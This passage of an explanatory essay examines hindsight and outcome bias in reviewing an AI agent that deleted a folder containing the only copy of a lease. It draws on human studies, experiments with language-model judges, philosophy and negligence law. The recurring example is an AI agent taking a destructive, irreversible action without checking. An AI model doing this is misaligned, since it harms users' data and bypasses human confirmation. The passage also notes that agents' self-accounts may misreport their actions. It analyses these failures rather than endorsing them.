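| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |

People even rated him lower when he would have won money by choosing differently. Yet when Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment, seven said they ought to ignore the outcome. Four said they had ignored it, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

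Baron and Hershey don't claim that results are always irrelevant. If the records don't show what the decision-maker knew, a reviewer can reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision. Suppose one in ten of an agent's deletions is careless, and that careless deletions destroy something important 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for careful ones. Out of 10,000 deletions, the 1,000 careless ones cause 50 losses and the 9,000 careful ones cause 9. A reviewer who knows only that there was a loss should think it about 85 per cent likely that the deletion was careless. But if the records include the decision context and the reviewer can see how careful the agent was, the loss adds nothing to that judgement.

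Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

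Some of that shift may have been sensible inference, because a short case summary leaves out much of what the anaesthetist did, but 30 points is a lot to infer from severity alone. The wording of the question may also matter. A survey on malpractice cases asked primary care physicians whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. Their answers changed substantially when the symptoms were changed, but barely when the outcome was. It may help to ask a reviewer what the right action was before asking whether someone acted acceptably.

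### People judging an AI system

Few experiments have tested how people judge an AI system after a bad result. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to a harmful outcome. On average, they rated the outcome as more foreseeable for the AI (67.9) than for the user (38.1), and they blamed the AI more.

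This doesn't establish outcome bias, because nobody read a version that ended well. The paper also offers other explanations, such as that the AI acted closer in time to the harm and had broken a moral norm. But the foreseeability ratings suggest that reviewers could easily mistake a model's broad general knowledge for a sign that the system should have foreseen the harm. A model can know a great deal about leases and still have no way of knowing that this folder contained one.

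### Language models as judges

Companies increasingly use language models to review the work of agents, so it matters whether models make the same errors as people. The clearest test of hindsight bias in current models had fairly reassuring results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. Each model first estimated how likely a consequence was. In a separate call, the model was told that the consequence had occurred, but that it should set this aside and estimate from the situation alone.

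GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings all gave slightly lower estimates after learning the outcome, the opposite of what hindsight bias would produce. The instruction to ignore the outcome seems to have helped, since Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher without it. The answer format also mattered. When Jhang asked Gemini Flash at its higher setting for five weighted estimates instead of one, its estimates after learning the outcome rose by 4.5 points relative to its estimates beforehand. The situations come from a public dataset, so they may also have been in the models' training data. Estimating the probability of an everyday event is also much less serious than deciding whether an agent was at fault for destroying data.

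*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on outcome bias. The researchers collected 1,255 attempts by agents to write tests for known software bugs. Model judges read each attempt and rated the quality of the work. To see how informative the ratings were, the researchers compared them with a hidden check of whether the test reliably detected the real bug. For the largest judge, Qwen3 32B, a randomly chosen success had a 0.728 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure.

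When the judge was also told whether the agent's test had run and failed on the faulty code, as a good test should, the figure rose by 0.103. The judge had become better at picking out successful work, but it had been instructed to rate how well the agent had worked, and its rating now depended partly on the result. A company that combined this rating with the result would count the result twice.

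Hiding the raw output of the agent's tools, so that the judge had only the agent's own account, made no clear difference. The accounts may have been accurate enough to replace the evidence, or the judges may have made little use of the evidence even when they had it. The second possibility would be a serious weakness in a review of a deletion, where the agent's account could be wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related failing of model judges called "fallacy oversight", in which the judge focuses on whether the final result is correct and overlooks faulty steps along the way.

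Later events can also legitimately change how a reviewer judges a step. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had the fixed-option model Jev rank the 2,849 actions in 167 agent sessions by how much each contributed. As Jev received more of what happened afterwards, its rankings moved further from those it had made with only the earlier history. When it had the whole session, actions were an average of 3.3 places from their original rank, in sessions averaging about 17 actions. In a household task, Jev gave some early steps more credit once it could see that heating a mug had depended on them. The added credit correctly reflects what those steps contributed, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a judgement about what the agent could have known when it took them.

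Hindsight can also affect how a case is described before any judge reads it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared case descriptions from medical benchmarks with the information on record when the same patients arrived at an emergency department. Models made the correct diagnosis 13 to 19 percentage points more often from the benchmark descriptions. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the descriptions may be easier for other reasons. Similarly, whoever writes an incident report on a deleted lease will naturally mention the index and leave out the forty other files the agent read, so a judge who works from the report has an easier problem than the agent had.

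### When the transcript is longer than the judge's context

A model judge has the same limits as the agent it reviews. If a transcript is too long for its context window, a harness has to search, split or summarise it. If the harness loses the index entry, the judge may report that the agent never had it. If the transcript fits but includes text that the agent's own harness had already removed, the judge may make the opposite error and assume the agent still had that text. A judge can also make mistakes about material it does have, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it read transcripts for the METR inquiry.

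The experiments on judges mostly avoid this difficulty. Yan and colleagues made 20,825 calls to their judges with 42.5 million input tokens, or about 2,000 per call. Even at that length, the four smaller judges added nothing measurable to what the visible result and the cost already indicated. The largest judge did add something, but eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, accounted for more than half of its contribution.

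Reviewing each step separately can match the judge's information to the agent's. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge receives only the information the agent had at that step, including the list of tools. This removes hindsight about later events. It also keeps out text the agent had lost, provided the saved text is the true decision context. In the token budget used earlier, however, reading the full input at each of 42 steps takes 22 times as many tokens as reading the session once. To review a single disputed command, the reviewer needs only one decision context.

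Some questions don't need a model judge. *GroundEval* (2026) uses fixed rules to check, for example, whether the agent had access to a piece of evidence and whether that evidence existed at the time. Such rules can keep a reviewer from blaming an agent for missing a file that didn't exist until the next day, though they can't determine whether a deletion was reasonable.

### Keeping the result from the reviewer

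Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome when he told them to, and warning people about hindsight bias in general has little effect. Language models have similar trouble ignoring other kinds of information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the description omitted the person's race and gender. The gap between the two answers is in log-odds, where a gap of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

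| What GPT-4.1 received | Mean gap from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| The full description | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 |
| A redacted version after the full one, in the same conversation | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced the models' average preference for some groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model would have given without the information. Letting the model put a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself solved the problem, because the copy never saw the information. But GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24 to 35 per cent of the cases where its instructions called for ignoring the information. Christian and Mazor didn't test whether models can ignore outcomes, and Jhang's results suggest that newer models can do so when asked, at least in simple cases. Withholding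 the outcome is still safer, since it takes almost no effort with a model and doesn't depend on the model's ability to ignore it.

Human reviewers can do the equivalent in two stages. The reviewer first gets the decision context without the outcome, writes down what the agent should have done and rates what it did. The reviewer learns about the lease only after that. The reviewer may then change the rating, but has to name the fact that justifies the change and show that it was in the decision context or that the agent could have found it. Experiments support withholding the outcome more strongly than they support this exact procedure, which nobody appears to have tested on agents' transcripts.

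Reviewers can also infer a bad outcome from the request for a review, since people rarely ask for one when nothing went wrong. To prevent this, a firm could mix the disputed deletion with several that ended well and have the reviewer rate them all. When blinding isn't possible, considering alternatives may help. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) found that neuropsychologists who already knew a diagnosis showed less hindsight bias if they first wrote down a reason each of the other possible diagnoses might have been correct.

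### The best act on the facts and on the evidence

Blinding assumes that a decision should be judged on the information the decision-maker had, an assumption philosophers have debated. Frank Jackson gave the standard example in a 1991 article. A physician, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

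Jill should give whichever of B and C is the cure if "right" means best given all the facts, but she should give A if it means best given her evidence. Nearly everyone agrees that a sensible doctor would give A, even though Jill knows that A isn't the best drug given all the facts. She therefore can't use a standard based only on the facts to decide which drug to give.

Defenders of the fact-based standard reply that it makes better sense of advice. If Jill asks a pharmacist who knows that B is the cure, the pharmacist should tell her to give B, not the drug that seemed best given what she knew. A supporter of the evidence-based standard can answer that the pharmacist's reply changes her evidence. G. E. Moore took a middle position in *Ethics* (1912), arguing that an act can be wrong because of its consequences even if the person who did it deserves no blame. A reviewer can use both standards,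 looking at the facts to find what would have prevented the loss and at the agent's evidence to judge whether it made a mistake.

Suppose deleting a file carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000, while keeping it means a loss of 2 in storage and clutter. The expected loss from deleting it is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so deletion is the better choice. Under the evidence-based standard, it remains the better choice even if this turns out to be the one file in a thousand that mattered.

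Now suppose the agent could find out for 0.2 whether the file matters, for example by reading an index. It pays 0.2 every time, and in one case out of a thousand it learns that it should keep the file, at a cost of 2. The expected cost is

0.2 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.202

| Policy | Expected cost per file | Over 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every file | 2 | 20,000, with no losses |
| Delete without checking | 1 | 10,000, from about ten losses |
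| Check, then decide | 0.202 | 2,020, with no losses |

If the check was available, the agent was at fault for not checking, and it was equally at fault in the 9,990 or so deletions that did no harm. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it detects an important file with probability *q* and never raises a false alarm, the expected loss is 1.2 − 0.998*q*, so the check is worth running if it catches more than about one important file in five.

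Hindsight can distort both parts of this calculation. Fischhoff estimated that learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and more than doubled them for unlikely outcomes. If that carries over to much rarer events than he tested, a reviewer who knows about the loss will estimate that its probability beforehand was at least 0.2 per cent. The expected loss from deleting the file is then at least 2, so the reviewer will mistake a sound decision for a bad one.

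The missing check can also look more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Suppose the 0.1 per cent risk had ten equally likely sources, such as the file being the only copy, a legal dispute or a program that still used the file, and each needed a separate check costing 0.2. Each check would prevent an expected loss of only 0.1, so none would be worth making. A reviewer who knows which danger was real compares a single check costing 0.2 with a loss of 1,000. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer should ask which checks the agent could have listed beforehand and what their total cost would have been.

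### What courts ask about negligence

Negligence law judges people by what a reasonable person in their position knew or should have known, so they can be held responsible for some evidence they didn't have. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an English case, a hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant. The disinfectant seeped in through invisible cracks, and the contaminated anaesthetic paralysed two patients in 1947. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because the danger wasn't well known in 1947, although it was by the time of the trial. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

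The file example closely follows the American judge Learned Hand's negligence test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Under this test, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Here the burden is 0.2 and the expected harm is 1, so omitting the check would count as negligence. Courts don't usually apply the formula as arithmetic, partly because they rarely have such figures.

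An AI system isn't a legal person, so a court would ask these questions about the people and companies involved with it. What a firm should have known about its agent also changes over time. Before 2026, a firm might plausibly not have known that compaction can drop a rule typed into a chat. After Yue's widely reported incident and several published experiments, a firm would find it harder to argue that it didn't know.

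Jurors have the same difficulty with hindsight as everyone else. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), about a quarter of the participants asked to decide in advance thought a city should pay for a certain precaution against flooding. More than half of those asked to judge the same choice after a flood called the city negligent for not paying. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

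### What Anthropic asks of its models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It lists limited information among the ways Claude's position differs from a human professional's. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to, understand the wider situation or remember earlier conversations. Anthropic concludes that Claude may therefore need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high. For autonomous work, the constitution suggests that a pause for human confirmation is usually most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

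The reasoning in the file example is similar. A model that doesn't know whether a folder matters should take that into account and check. But the constitution also treats delay as a real drawback, and recommends continuing to work in the meantime, such as by making choices that people can easily reverse. An agent that moved "old scans" to a holding folder for a month would have cleared it from the shared drive without needing to know about the lease.

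### A right to an explanation

Someone affected by an automated decision may care less about fault than about what the system took into account, and European law gives people some rights to find out. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to a regulator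 or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

An explanation of how different data would have changed the result resembles a removal test, but it can mislead if text was lost before it reached the model. Suppose an agent screens job applications, and compaction drops one applicant's professional certificate. The employer could truthfully say that she would have got an interview with a certificate, even though she had sent one. A useful explanation would also have to include what information the model had when it rejected her, which the employer can't provide without a record of the decision context. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't be enough either, because its account may not describe what it actually did.

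Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it covers the same class of systems for which the EU has postponed the main duties, including logging. It wouldn't help the property firm, because the agent's deletion of a folder wasn't a decision about a person.

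### Who answers for what the model lacked

If an agent acted sensibly on incomplete information, it seems natural to blame whoever left the rest out. Another of Learned Hand's cases supports this view. In 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the tugs' owners responsible, although few tugs carried radios at the time. A firm that builds a harness likewise determines what can reach the model, and it can test its clearing and compaction rules before anyone relies on them. The model can't change those rules, and the user often doesn't know they exist.

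Companies also can't easily pass responsibility to the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

The main counterargument is that missing information doesn't excuse an agent that had reason to suspect a gap, for example because it saw a placeholder where the index used to be. Even without such a sign, an agent can ask before it does something irreversible, and whether it does depends largely on how its developer trained it. If the harness's maker bore all the responsibility, developers would have less reason to train models to check. The maker of a general-purpose harness also can't foresee every task, and may never learn that a client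 keeps its only copy of a lease in a folder called "old scans".

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the lease case, that could be the office manager, who could have mentioned the lease in one sentence. But she would have had to know that the agent was about to delete the folder and couldn't tell what was in it. Otherwise, she would have had to describe everything important on the drive, which would have been far more work. The harness builder could have made every deletion reversible for a small cost per file, which would also have protected clients from dangers nobody had thought of.

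Calabresi's test is more useful for deciding who should make the repair than who deserves blame. If the manager had known that the agent was about to delete the lease and had deliberately said nothing, most people would hold her responsible, even if the harness could easily have stopped the deletion. Several parties can also be at fault at once: the builder for a harness that dropped the index entry and left no record of it, the developer for a model that deletes folders it hasn't examined, and the firm for giving such an agent permission to delete the only copy of anything.
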